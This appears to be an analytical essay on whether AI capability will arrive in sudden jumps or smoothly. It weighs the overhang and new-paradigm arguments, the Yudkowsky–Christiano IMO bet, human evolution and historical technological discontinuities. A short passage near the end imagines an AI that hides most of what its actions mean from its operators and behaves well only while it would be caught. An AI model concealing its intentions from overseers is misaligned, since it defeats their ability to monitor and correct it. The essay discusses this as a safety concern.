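According to the overhang argument, the size of the jump also depends on what the new idea can be combined with. Current language models store far more facts than any person remembers, process hundreds of pages at once and write much faster than anyone can. If they lack just one idea needed for AGI, such as a way to keep learning from their own work and revise their concepts as they go, then the first system that has it could have all these advantages from the start. Even a very crude version might be better than people at most things.

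The longer a new idea stays undiscovered while everything else about AI improves, the bigger the jump when someone finds it. Suppose a research project takes a person 100 hours. An AI can do 90 hours of that work at 50 times human speed, but a person has to do the other 10. The project now takes 1.8 hours of machine time and 10 hours of human time, or 11.8 hours in all. If a new idea lets the AI do the rest at the same speed, the total falls to 2 hours, which is almost six times faster. If the AI had worked only at human speed, the same idea would have left the total at 100 hours.

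Hardware can accumulate in the same way. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes a hardware overhang, in which so much computing power is available when AGI arrives that its owners can copy it cheaply or run it very fast. AI Impacts doubts that cheap copying can cause a jump by itself. Almost all software costs a lot to write and little to copy, but a new audio player, for example, normally replaces one that was only slightly worse and already ran on just as many machines. Copying could still make an existing jump much larger. This is consistent with the overhang argument, in which the new idea starts the jump and the accumulated advantages only affect its size.

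The argument assumes that the new idea can be added to existing systems and works reasonably well the first time. If developers spend years adding half-working versions of it to their models, they will use up the overhang gradually. And if the idea requires a completely different kind of AI, developers will be able to reuse the chips and the text on the internet, but not the trained models.

### Byrnes's case for a new paradigm

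In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that language models lack the simple core, and that companies make up for this with enormous amounts of compute and engineering. He expects someone to eventually find a completely different, "brain-like" algorithm that can reach artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field.

His estimates are far from the usual ones. He guesses that one consumer gaming graphics processor would be enough to train an AGI that matches a human in ability and speed, using a thousandth of the training compute that went into language models in 2022. Once the new approach does anything that looks like a step towards AGI, he expects it to need between 0 and 30 person-years of further research to reach ASI. He says the scenario *AI 2027*, which extrapolates from language models, assumes millions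 of person-years of research for the same stage. He expects this stage to take at most two years, and he does not rule out that a single training run could complete it.

His first reason is that a single human brain design already works in every field. A person piloting an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets much better at it within hours, without needing a research project or a new brain design first. An AI with the same ability would not need separate development for each use, so much of the engineering that language models require would be unnecessary.

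His second reason is that the two kinds of system learn differently. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which gives them useful skills early but, he argues, also limits them to roughly what people already know. He compares the brain-like approach to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero from nothing to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level took very little more. Children seem to learn similarly. Those who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, whereas a language model trained on data without grammar would not invent any.

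Third, Byrnes thinks that supporters of gradual progress need to explain what would slow progress down. Even if developers add every easy improvement early, some other obstacle must leave the AI good enough to look like a path to AGI, yet keep it from becoming ASI despite hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of any obstacle that would do both. If developers did get stuck, they could draw on an overhang of knowledge in about 100,000 neuroscience papers that nobody currently knows how to use.

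His jump is also different from an intelligence explosion. He borrows a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which in words is

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{effort}}{\text{difficulty}}$$

Suppose the rate of progress is effort divided by difficulty, and both start at 100, so the rate is 1. In the usual story about self-improving AI, effort might rise to 10,000 while difficulty rises to 500, making the rate 20. Byrnes expects the same acceleration with effort still at 100, because a new paradigm lowers the difficulty to 5. He thinks the important part will already be over by the time AI is good enough at research to improve itself.

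Language models might find the new algorithm themselves, which would make its discovery part of an ordinary feedback loop. Byrnes doubts they will be more than useful tools for finding it, like search engines and programming libraries. He also thinks it would make little difference who found it, since the discovery would reduce the difficulty just as much.

### Would the first version be any good?

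New ideas usually work badly at first. If this one does too, the premise that each step brings a large gain immediately is false, even if the other three premises are true. Language models, for example, have a core simple enough to explain in a short tutorial, but it took years of engineering to get from the first transformers to current models.

Suppose the first brain-like AGI needs 1,000 times as much compute as the final version. Halving the requirement ten times would close that gap, which would take two and a half years at three months per halving, or ten weeks at one week per halving. If the finished algorithm needs only one gaming processor, as Byrnes estimates, a company with 100,000 of them could train a version that is many thousands of times less efficient. Useful AGI would then probably appear in a large data centre well before anyone could train it at home, and the rest of the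 world would have time to notice. Inefficiency may therefore be the kind of limit that Byrnes says he can't think of.

Byrnes answers that developers would remove the obvious inefficiencies while the new algorithm still looked irrelevant, because nobody would wait a year for a training run when a few months of work could make it much faster. He also stresses that hardly anyone will pay attention to a new approach until it does something language models can't, and language models can do a great deal. On this account, early versions would perform poorly and attract little notice or money. Visible usefulness would still jump, although a graph of the technology itself might show years of steady improvement beforehand.

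Evolution provides another argument for gradual progress. Natural selection generally keeps only changes that help immediately, so each part of the brain's algorithm was probably useful when it appeared, and an AI with half of the parts should be of some use. But engineers may find the parts in a different order, and the AI might then do little until the last one is added. Similarly, a modern steam engine descends from cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copies its parts one at a time may have nothing that moves until the engine is complete.

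AI Impacts considers whether some technologies might still "start high". The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, with no series of smaller ones before it, but hardly anyone cared about width. If the first AGI had some new trait that could transform the economy, the group argues, older measures such as the ability to turn resources into profit should jump too, and such jumps are rare. It has not searched systematically for technologies that started high. It also points out that humans are general intelligences well below the best possible AGI, so weak general intelligence is clearly possible.

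### Hardware and other simple inventions

A shortage of hardware, like a poor first version, could make the gains from a new idea gradual. *Secret sauce for intelligence* notes that researchers might discover everything important about intelligence early and still lack the computing power to run the resulting algorithm cheaply. If that algorithm needed 100 times the available compute, and the amount people could afford doubled every two years, capability might rise over about 13 years without a jump. This objection was stronger when computers were slower. Today's data centres give a new algorithm far more hardware to start with, and if Byrnes is even roughly right about the single processor, hardware would not be the limit.

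AI Impacts also disputes the claim that if intelligence is simple, inventing it would probably cause a sudden jump. Society has invented many simple things, and large discontinuities are rare, so even if simple inventions cause them unusually often, the chance in any one case is still low. The group would find the argument compelling if there were strong reason to think that intelligence is especially simple even compared with other inventions, and that very simple inventions do cause discontinuities.

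Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when someone could have invented them many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics with a million-dollar prize, which might turn out to have an elegant proof. These examples make it plausible that a simple idea could go undiscovered for a long time despite a large reward. They give much less support to the claim that the idea would bring an enormous gain as soon as it was found, because only the chain reaction comes close among the inventions he lists.

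### Has someone already found the core?

The second premise, that the core is still missing, may be out of date. Christiano uses the term "prosaic AI" for AGI that developers could build without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. If that is possible, the main discoveries have already happened, and developers would only need to add compute, refine known methods and engineer them well.

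In discussing the one-algorithm argument, AI Impacts allows that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, may already be the one algorithm and lack only hardware and adjustment. In that case most people would expect continuous progress, though supporters of the missing-quantity model could still expect a jump from the hardware. Someone who is certain that intelligence has a simple core can still expect smooth growth, because the jump may already have happened. *Secret sauce for intelligence* adds a weaker version, in which one large discovery remains but takes years of tinkering to work well.

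Byrnes rejects the prosaic view because he does not believe that language models will ever reach ASI, even with further training and added software. *Foom & Doom 1* states this belief without arguing for it. He discussed it further in an early 2026 interview with Liron, the host of Doom Debates, who pointed out that AI agents were now completing programming work that used to take people many hours. Byrnes said that language models can probably do more than he would have predicted if forced to guess beforehand. He also withdrew his old claim that they would "plateau", since even chess engines keep getting better at chess. He now claims that language models will never match a human brain in some respects, and that they struggle more the further a task is from anything in their training data.

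That is harder to test than a plateau because, as Byrnes says, there is so much training data that a new programming task can look a lot like something already in it. A clearer test is his earlier example of an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and grows it to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. If a language model does that with only more compute and ordinary engineering, it will be very hard to argue that the core was still missing.

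## What does each view predict, and where do the predictions differ?

An AI founding a billion-dollar business would resolve much of the disagreement, but it may be years before anyone can run that test. The four views also have consequences that people can check sooner. Those listed below follow from the definitions of the views, and actual supporters may hold looser versions.

| View | Size of jumps | Advance warning | Breadth of the gain | Effect of removing one component | How fast rivals catch up | Do past trends forecast the next model? |
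|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing-quantity | Large, at a threshold | Little in results, more in the quantity itself | Every task the low factor held back | Collapse, even if the component is minor | Within weeks, if they can raise the same factor | Only until the threshold |
| Few-breakthroughs | Large, one for each idea | Almost none | Wide | Collapse if it is a key idea, otherwise a small loss | Slowly while the idea is secret, faster afterwards | Only between breakthroughs |
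| Smooth-scaling | None | Years | Wide but gradual | A loss that more compute can usually make up | As fast as they can get compute | Yes |
| Many-small-innovations | Small and frequent | Good for the total, poor for any one improvement | Narrow for each improvement, wide for the total | A slight loss | Slowly, because they need most of the improvements | Yes, on average |

The missing-quantity model allows some warning because people can measure the low factor. In the earlier example of a 100-step task, an engineer who tracked the error rate per step would have expected the rise in success. People can't track a conceptual breakthrough this way before someone has the idea.

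Researchers often test a component by removing it, which they call an ablation, but the results are easy to misread. Suppose a system's 19-fold gain comes from 100 improvements of 3% each. Removing one lowers performance by about 3%. If the same gain comes from two ideas, each worth a factor of about 4.4, removing either one leaves less than a quarter of the performance. A large loss is therefore evidence against the many-small-innovations view, but it doesn't show that the component was a great idea. *Missing gear for intelligence* quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a few simple gears can make up 2% of a machine's mass and account for far more than 2% of its performance. His example is feral children, who lack only what other people would have taught them, which he considers a shallow but important part of human intelligence.

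The many-small-innovations view predicts reliable trends because random variation mostly averages out. If a field makes 100 independent improvements in an average year, the number will usually fall between about 80 and 120. If it makes one large improvement every ten years on average, most years will have none, and a trend line fitted to those years can't be used to predict when the next one will come.

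### The decision tree

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* arranges several of these questions in a decision tree. The first is whether the hardware or the software needed for AGI will arrive last.

If hardware comes last, progress is smooth as long as a system with almost enough compute would be almost as capable as AGI. If that system would be far weaker, the final increase in compute causes a jump, as in the missing-quantity model.

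In the tree, if software comes last, the outcome depends first on whether the last step is a missing gear that makes the rest of the system work. If it is, even a minor step causes a jump. Otherwise, the last breakthrough causes a jump if few are left, but not if the number left is intermediate or huge.

The project plans to define "few" by comparing the future with the history of AI. It tentatively counts three major paradigms so far (knowledge engineering, deep search and deep learning) and perhaps ten times as many decent-sized breakthroughs, such as the transformer. "Few" would then mean at most two more paradigms and nine more breakthroughs. "Intermediate" would mean three to nine more paradigms and 10 to 100 more breakthroughs, and "huge" would mean more than that.

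These ranges depend on how a breakthrough is defined, and the project admits that it hasn't settled on a definition. It cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who names four advances that AGI still needs, including cumulative learning and the ability to manage one's own mental activity. Four would count as few and lead to a jump if these are ordinary breakthroughs, but it would count as intermediate and lead to no jump if they are paradigms. The project also thinks that each item on Russell's list might be a series of breakthroughs, which would change the prediction too.

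Another problem with the "few" range is that it includes zero. The project explicitly says the range covers the case where current deep learning reaches AGI with minor improvements and somewhat more compute. But if no breakthroughs remain, no last breakthrough can cause a jump, so that case belongs on the hardware branch, where progress may well be smooth. The project also treats short timelines as a sign that few breakthroughs remain, so someone who expects AGI soon because scaling works so well could end up on a branch that leads to a jump, which is the opposite of what they believe.

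### Telling the two jump models apart

A sudden rise on a chart is consistent with both jump models, but it may mean very little if nobody had tried to improve that measure before. AI Impacts raises this doubt about AlphaZero, which some people regard as a discontinuity in the ability to play several games with one system. The group hadn't investigated whether anyone had put much effort into that ability. It would expect more discontinuities around AGI if recent AI progress included a substantial one on a measure that people had already worked on.

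When a capability jump is real, its cause is the best evidence for choosing between the two models. In the missing-quantity model, the last change before the jump is small and engineers already knew how to make it. Whether they knew how is more informative than the size of the change, since a conceptual breakthrough may take only a few lines of code. Researchers can test this by going back to the old system and raising only the suspected quantity. If the jump appears, no new idea was necessary. If the system also needs a new training method, the quantity wasn't enough on its own. A small design change that nobody had thought of falls between the two models, and whether to call it a breakthrough is partly a matter of taste.

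The time rivals take to copy the result is weaker evidence. A company can increase a known quantity within weeks, but if rivals need a hundred times more compute, they may take years to build the data centres. They can copy a conceptual breakthrough within weeks if someone publishes it. Copying time is most informative when rivals have similar hardware and know only that a jump happened, because they then have to find the cause themselves.

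In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepts that a powerful AI will have slightly worse precursors, but denies that their effects will be only slightly smaller. His example is the Wright brothers, who built prototypes before their first powered aeroplane, but not ones that flew 80% slower. Similarly, an AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the ability of one with all 20. He also asks which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. Christiano still expects something nearly as useful to come first, because developers aim for usefulness.

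Both jump models therefore allow for nearly complete systems that achieved little. Under the missing-quantity model, correcting a single value would make such a system work, whereas under the few-breakthroughs model it lacks an idea, and adjusting its existing parts would not be enough. A surviving failed system can thus be better evidence than the successful one, because researchers can test whether changing one value fixes it. The same test applies to recent cases such as the first reasoning models.

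### A worked example of updating

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine such observations. It multiplies the prior probability of each view $V_i$ by the probability of the evidence $E$ if that view is true, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

$$P(V_i \mid E) = \frac{P(V_i)\,P(E \mid V_i)}{\sum_j P(V_j)\,P(E \mid V_j)}$$

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a forecaster gives each jump model a prior probability of 20% and each of the other two views 30%. A new AI system then scores far above the trend on many unrelated benchmarks. She thinks this had a 30% chance under either jump model and a 3% chance under either of the other views. Six weeks later, several rivals with similar hardware match the result without having seen how the first company did it. Given the jump, she puts the chance of that at 60% under the missing-quantity model, 15% under the few-breakthroughs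 model and 30% under each of the other two views.

| View | At the start | After the jump | After rivals match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing-quantity | 20% | 43% | 71% |
| Few-breakthroughs | 20% | 43% | 18% |
| Smooth-scaling | 30% | 7% | 5% |
| Many-small-innovations | 30% | 7% | 5% |

The jump makes both jump models more likely without favouring either. The copying then favours the missing-quantity model by four to one (60% to 15%). But if she believed that ideas leak quickly between companies, she might replace the 15% with 45%, and the final figures for the two jump models would be 53% and 39%. Her conclusion therefore depends as much on her guess about how well companies keep secrets as on what she knows about intelligence.

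### The Olympiad forecasts

In their conversations of late 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a way to test their views against each other. Christiano expected a gradual takeoff, which he had already defined as world output doubling over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky took the opposite side because he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. These forecasts differ sharply, but Yudkowsky could not collect on a bet if he were right, because he would be dead.

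Yudkowsky and Christiano had difficulty finding a disagreement that would resolve sooner. Yudkowsky suggested some events he thought more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, or a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano didn't expect many such programmers either, and expected spending on that scale only after the main danger from AI had arrived. They also looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make a risky prediction too, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve in time.

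Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from early 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal under contest conditions in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" for the technical capability by the end of 2025, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually problem 6 by his rule, in at least one of those contests.

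In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), three former medallists graded each of the OpenAI model's proofs, and it scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold. Google's model got the same score (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). According to a comment under Christiano's post, the betting market on the question resolved to "yes", with Christiano's confirmation. Neither model solved problem 6, so the 2025 results did not contradict his forecast about the hardest problem.

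Yudkowsky made the better forecast, but only by a factor of two. Someone who had trusted both men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, or 67% to 33%, which Christiano called one bit of epistemic credit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained much less, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%, a ratio of only about 1.1. It would take five independent two-to-one results in the same direction to go from equal trust to more than 95% trust in one man. Both men thought a gold medal was unlikely, and a commenter who had put the chance at 30%, based only on an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought, did better than either.

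The factor of two also depends on rather accidental details. In *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, Christiano explains that he first said less than 4%, before looking at actual problems and medal thresholds. He raised his estimate after realising that some years' problems are easy for machines and that an AI would get four tries. If he had kept to 4%, the same result would have favoured Yudkowsky by at least four to one. An hour or two of reading about a maths contest could therefore halve Yudkowsky's advantage without changing what either man believed about AI.

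Christiano wrote beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He would update somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the years without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened. He also warned that the result would have little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving.

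A surprisingly early result is evidence of fast progress, but not necessarily of a jump. Alexander Wei, the OpenAI researcher who announced the company's gold medal, predicted in 2021 that AI would score 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic. Forecasters can be wrong by that much even when progress follows a steep but steady trend.

The difficulty of the problems makes the contest even less informative. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, concludes in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the contest gave the models very little chance to show a new ability. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The models solved five problems rated between 5 and 25, but not the sixth, which was rated 50. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and its specialised system AlphaProof had solved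 one rated 40 in 2024. So the models solved nothing harder than AI had solved before, and the sixth problem was too hard to reveal a moderate improvement.

Epoch AI sees reliability as the real advance. Each model could submit only one answer per problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. The publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro had already solved the problem rated 25 and come close on two others, but only with many attempts and a procedure for picking the best. This looks a bit like the missing-quantity model, because a modest gain in reliability took the score past the threshold for gold. It also fits smooth scaling, because Google's systems had solved four problems and reached silver standard in 2024, so the best score rose by one problem in a year. But Willison notes that people had to translate the 2024 problems into formal mathematical language, and that the systems took up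 to three days on some of them. In 2025 a single model won gold within the time limit. The rise would look much steeper if it included only general-purpose models that worked under contest conditions.

### What depends on the answer

Some forecasts estimate how much compute AGI needs and then project when developers will be able to afford it. This method works best if scaling is smooth, but it can also work on the many-small-innovations view if the forecaster includes the gains from better algorithms and those gains continue at the usual rate. In the missing-quantity model, the date depends on where the threshold is. If the estimate of the threshold could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction and compute grows fourfold a year, the date could be wrong by about three and a third years each way.

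Under the few-breakthroughs model, the error has no such limit. Suppose a compute forecast gives 2032. If the necessary idea comes in 2040, the forecast is at least eight years too early. If the idea comes in 2028 and cuts the compute requirement a thousandfold, the forecast may be several years too late. AGI would also be harder for a government to control under this model, since large data centres are much easier to monitor than researchers' ideas.

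The answer also affects how far ahead one developer could get. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* argues that a jump would make it highly likely that only one project has AGI at first, because one will presumably reach it before the others. Continuous progress could still leave only a few leading projects if fixed costs are high. If AI systems can easily trade knowledge and code improvements, one project's advances are more likely to spread to others.

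If rivals need only to raise a known quantity, they may catch up in weeks, whereas a secret idea could protect the leader for much longer. But even a short lead can matter if progress is fast enough. *Missing gear for intelligence* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky imagines that a competitor seven days behind ends up with far weaker technology. If capability doubles every 100 days, a seven-day lead makes the leader about 5% more capable. If it doubles every day, the leader is 128 times as capable. Being first to reach the necessary quantity would not give anyone a decisive advantage of this kind unless it also started a very fast feedback loop.

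*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), a map of disagreements about how to make AI do what people intend, raises two questions that matter for safety research. The first is whether there will be a discontinuity on the way to AGI, which would leave developers fewer chances to notice and correct mistakes. The second is whether current machine learning can scale up to AGI. If it can't, much of the safety work on today's systems may be irrelevant. Supporters of this work admit this, but argue that it is likely enough to carry over to be worth doing.

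If a jump in capability comes from a missing quantity, developers would have a much stronger system of a familiar kind. Their methods would still apply to it in principle, but nobody would have tested them at that level. Such a jump is a serious problem for plans in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, because the gap between them might be too wide. If the jump comes from a conceptual breakthrough, the new system might learn in a different way, and some methods might not apply to it at all.

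If progress is smooth, each system is only slightly stronger than the last, and developers can hope to see small failures before large ones. Yudkowsky doubts that this is enough. He imagines an AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean from its operators. It has a reason to behave well, because they would probably catch it if it didn't. A slightly better AI that can hide everything no longer has that reason. If he is right, good behaviour in the weaker system would be poor evidence of how the stronger one would behave, even though their abilities were almost the same.

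## What do human evolution and past technologies suggest?

Nobody has built AGI yet, so both sides argue from past examples, mostly the evolution of humans from apes, the history of inventions, and AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016.

### Humans and chimpanzees

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, and the parts of their genomes that can be aligned differ by just over 1%. Yet human technology has advanced as far as Moon landings, well beyond the twigs chimpanzees use to catch termites. If such a small change produced such a large gain in ability during evolution, small changes might also produce large gains in AI research. AI Impacts calls this argument "hominid variation".

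Supporters of either jump model can use the argument from human evolution, because it doesn't depend on what the small change was. The change fits the missing-quantity model if humans have more of something chimpanzees already had, and the few-breakthroughs model if humans have a faculty chimpanzees lack.

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel provided the best evidence for quantity. She dissolves brain tissue into a uniform liquid and counts the cell nuclei in samples of it. She and her colleagues found about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, 16 billion of them in the cortex. Her estimates for chimpanzees are about 28 billion and 6 billion, so humans have roughly three times as many. In primates, brain weight rises almost in proportion to the number of neurons, and the human brain weighs about what this rule predicts. Under the different rule that rodents follow, a brain with 86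 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. By this measure, the human brain is a large but otherwise ordinary primate brain. Tripling the neurons takes only one or two extra rounds of division in the cells that produce them, so a few mutations might be enough.

Neuron counts can't be the whole explanation for human abilities. If they were, AI developers might expect outsized gains from more hardware. The long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice as many as a person, though its lack of hands may also limit what it can do. Among humans, brain volume and intelligence scores have a correlation of about 0.24, so size accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores. Human brains were also close to their present size at least 300,000 years ago, long before farming began about 12,000 years ago.

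The main rival explanation is culture. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that humans succeed less because each is clever than because they learn from one another and so accumulate skills that nobody could have invented alone. One of his examples is the explorers Burke and Wills, who died in the Australian interior in 1861. They had been eating a fern that local people ate safely, but they had not prepared it properly.

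A 2007 experiment supports him. The psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On physical problems, such as finding hidden objects or comparing quantities, the children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% right. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children got about 74% right and the apes about a third. If the children's extra neurons had given them a general advantage, it should have appeared on both kinds of problem. The results suggest instead that children have a special ability to learn from others, although the apes had to learn from humans rather than from their own species.

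Still, even the cultural explanation doesn't clearly favour a new faculty. Suppose each generation invents ten useful tricks and learns a fraction $r$ of those its parents knew. The number of tricks in use then settles at

$$\frac{10}{1-r}$$

This gives 20 tricks if people copy half of what their parents knew, 100 if they copy 90%, and 1,000 if they copy 99%. Chimpanzees also pass on some skills, such as cracking nuts with stones, so our ancestors may only have needed to copy more faithfully. In that case, culture itself began to accumulate because one quantity, the share of skills copied, rose. The growth would also have been slow. With 99% copying, the number of tricks takes about 230 generations, or nearly 6,000 years, to come within 10% of its final level.

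### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano replies that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for being good at science or technology. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the "changing selection pressures" argument. The problems chimpanzees faced had little to do with the abilities that later gave humans their advantage, so it isn't surprising if some simple changes would have made them much better at accumulating culture. Similarly, breeders produced sheepdogs from wolves, which are no use for herding sheep, without first needing a larger brain. AI Impacts adds that evolution favoured short-term physical and social success, and that it's unclear whether humans were disproportionately better at this than earlier hominids.

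If Christiano is right, selecting apes for scientific ability from the start would have produced poor scientists long before good ones. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they should get useful systems before very powerful ones.

A comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* accepts that such changes existed, since human evolution is hard to explain without them. The commenter thinks the real question is whether AI developers would overlook equally simple changes. They might, because they don't select for usefulness directly. They train models to predict text or earn rewards, and then compare them on benchmarks. A small change that mainly improved something nobody was measuring could go unnoticed for years. But a company that sells its systems finds out fairly quickly what customers can't do with them,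 which is more feedback on usefulness than evolution provided on scientific ability.

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* gives another reason to doubt the parallel. It argues that our ancestors' abilities rose smoothly with brain size, and that culture then released an enormous stock of unused resources. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. AI developers already keep their code, their data and what they have learned from earlier models. They do train each new model from scratch, but they also use far more compute each time. If every model takes ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used

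$$0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + \dots \approx 0.11$$

times as much as the newest. Even a perfect way of reusing that compute would add only about 11%. This calculation leaves out what a model could learn after training. If millions of copies could each learn from their own work and share the results, that would be a closer parallel to the start of human culture.

Christiano's reply greatly weakens the argument from timing. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is a poor guide to how steeply AI will improve, because evolution didn't consistently select for the same thing. But his reply doesn't account for how broadly human ability extends. Brains that evolved for foraging and dealing with other people can also do particle physics, which played no part in our ancestors' survival. This is a good reason to think a gain in general ability could spread to many subjects at once, but it doesn't show that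 the gain would come suddenly.

### What the genome does and doesn't limit

The human genome holds 750 megabytes of information, which caps how much information the brain's inborn design can contain. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections, or about 17,000 for every bit in the genome. Genes therefore have to specify rules for growing a brain and for learning, rather than each individual connection. This makes the genome more like an AI's architecture and training program than like its trained parameters.

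The size of the genome doesn't limit how much computation the learning takes, or how long it takes to find the rules. Evolution tested them on vast numbers of animals over hundreds of millions of years.

The number of genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees is also less informative than it sounds, because it is compatible with all four views. The two genomes differ by about 35 million single-letter changes. Roughly half of these happened on the human side, and most have no effect. In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane estimated that natural selection could replace about one gene variant every 300 generations. Over seven million years, with 25 years to a generation, that allows about 930 replacements. Biologists dispute Haldane's assumptions, and the true number could be several times higher. A thousand changes might all be small improvements to the brain, or they might include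 one decisive improvement to the brain, with the rest affecting other parts of the body, such as the hips, skin and gut.

### A search for jumps in technology

The history of technology offers many more cases. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) collected inventions that might have caused a jump and found measures on which each might show one. It then calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend each new record was.

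The group examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of which were worth more than a century. Many of these came from short or messy trends. Only 14 jumps were both larger than a century and, in the researchers' judgement, clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events caused them:

| Event | Measure | Jump in years | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 | Start of a burst of pyramid building |
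| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ship | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Electricity replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A working cable after eight years without one |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by an object | 227 | Demand for a weapon of extreme range |
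| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | About 350 | Aircraft gained enough range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | Over 100 | New design theory and a valuable site |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 | New physics, a threshold and heavy spending |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets gained enough range |
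| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 | New class of materials |

The reasons are partly guesses. Grace (2020) discusses most of them in *Discontinuous progress in history*, but says the group has mostly not investigated in depth what makes jumps more likely. Still, the list has precedents for both jump models. Fission and the ceramic superconductors were discoveries, whereas the flight and the missile crossed the ocean once a steadily improving quantity became large enough. Neither model fits the *Great Eastern* or the Paris Gun very well, because people could probably have built something similar earlier if they had wanted it enough.

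Some of these jumps hardly mattered. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The size of its jump also depends on the curve fitted to earlier ships. AI Impacts estimates the jump at about 400 years of progress on a linear or exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years on a curve that accelerates towards infinity, which fits the earlier warships better.

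Jumps were most common in features, such as ship size, that are only part of what people want from a product. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, including doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. This supports the group's earlier claim that jumps in narrow measures usually don't carry over to value for money. Neither of the two AI trends had a jump of more than ten years. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

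About 32% of the trends had at least one large, clear jump. The rate for technology in general is probably lower, because the group deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to jump. Even so, Grace concluded that such jumps are more common than she had thought, though not very common, and that they account for about 14% of all the progress in the trends.

Grace's most useful observation may be that sharp changes in the rate of progress tended to coincide with jumps. Fifteen of the trends had such a change, and in 14 of them at least one coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for instance, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year and then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress, even if the jump itself were modest.

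### Bombs, aircraft and guns

Before 1945, explosives took roughly a thousand years to go from about half the power of TNT to about twice its power, or one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT for their weight. That increase is about 11 doublings, which would have taken 5,600 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' more detailed calculation gives about 7,000 years.

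Nuclear weapons are therefore the best precedent for a conceptual breakthrough that brings an enormous gain at once. They also show that even a crude first version can cause a jump. The Hiroshima bomb split less than 2% of its uranium, but each split nucleus releases so much more energy than a chemical reaction that this hardly mattered. However, nuclear weapons don't clearly separate the two jump models, because a bomb needs a critical mass of material as well as the idea of fission, and the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

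The physicists who designed the atomic bomb could already use theory to predict roughly what to expect. Steam power developed in the opposite order. Thomas Savery patented his steam pump in 1698, but Sadi Carnot didn't work out the theory of how efficient such engines can be until 1824. The early engines were very wasteful, and engineers improved them largely by trial and error. Deep learning has so far been more like steam, because developers often find out what works long before anyone can explain it. The first version of a new idea is therefore less likely to be close to its best.

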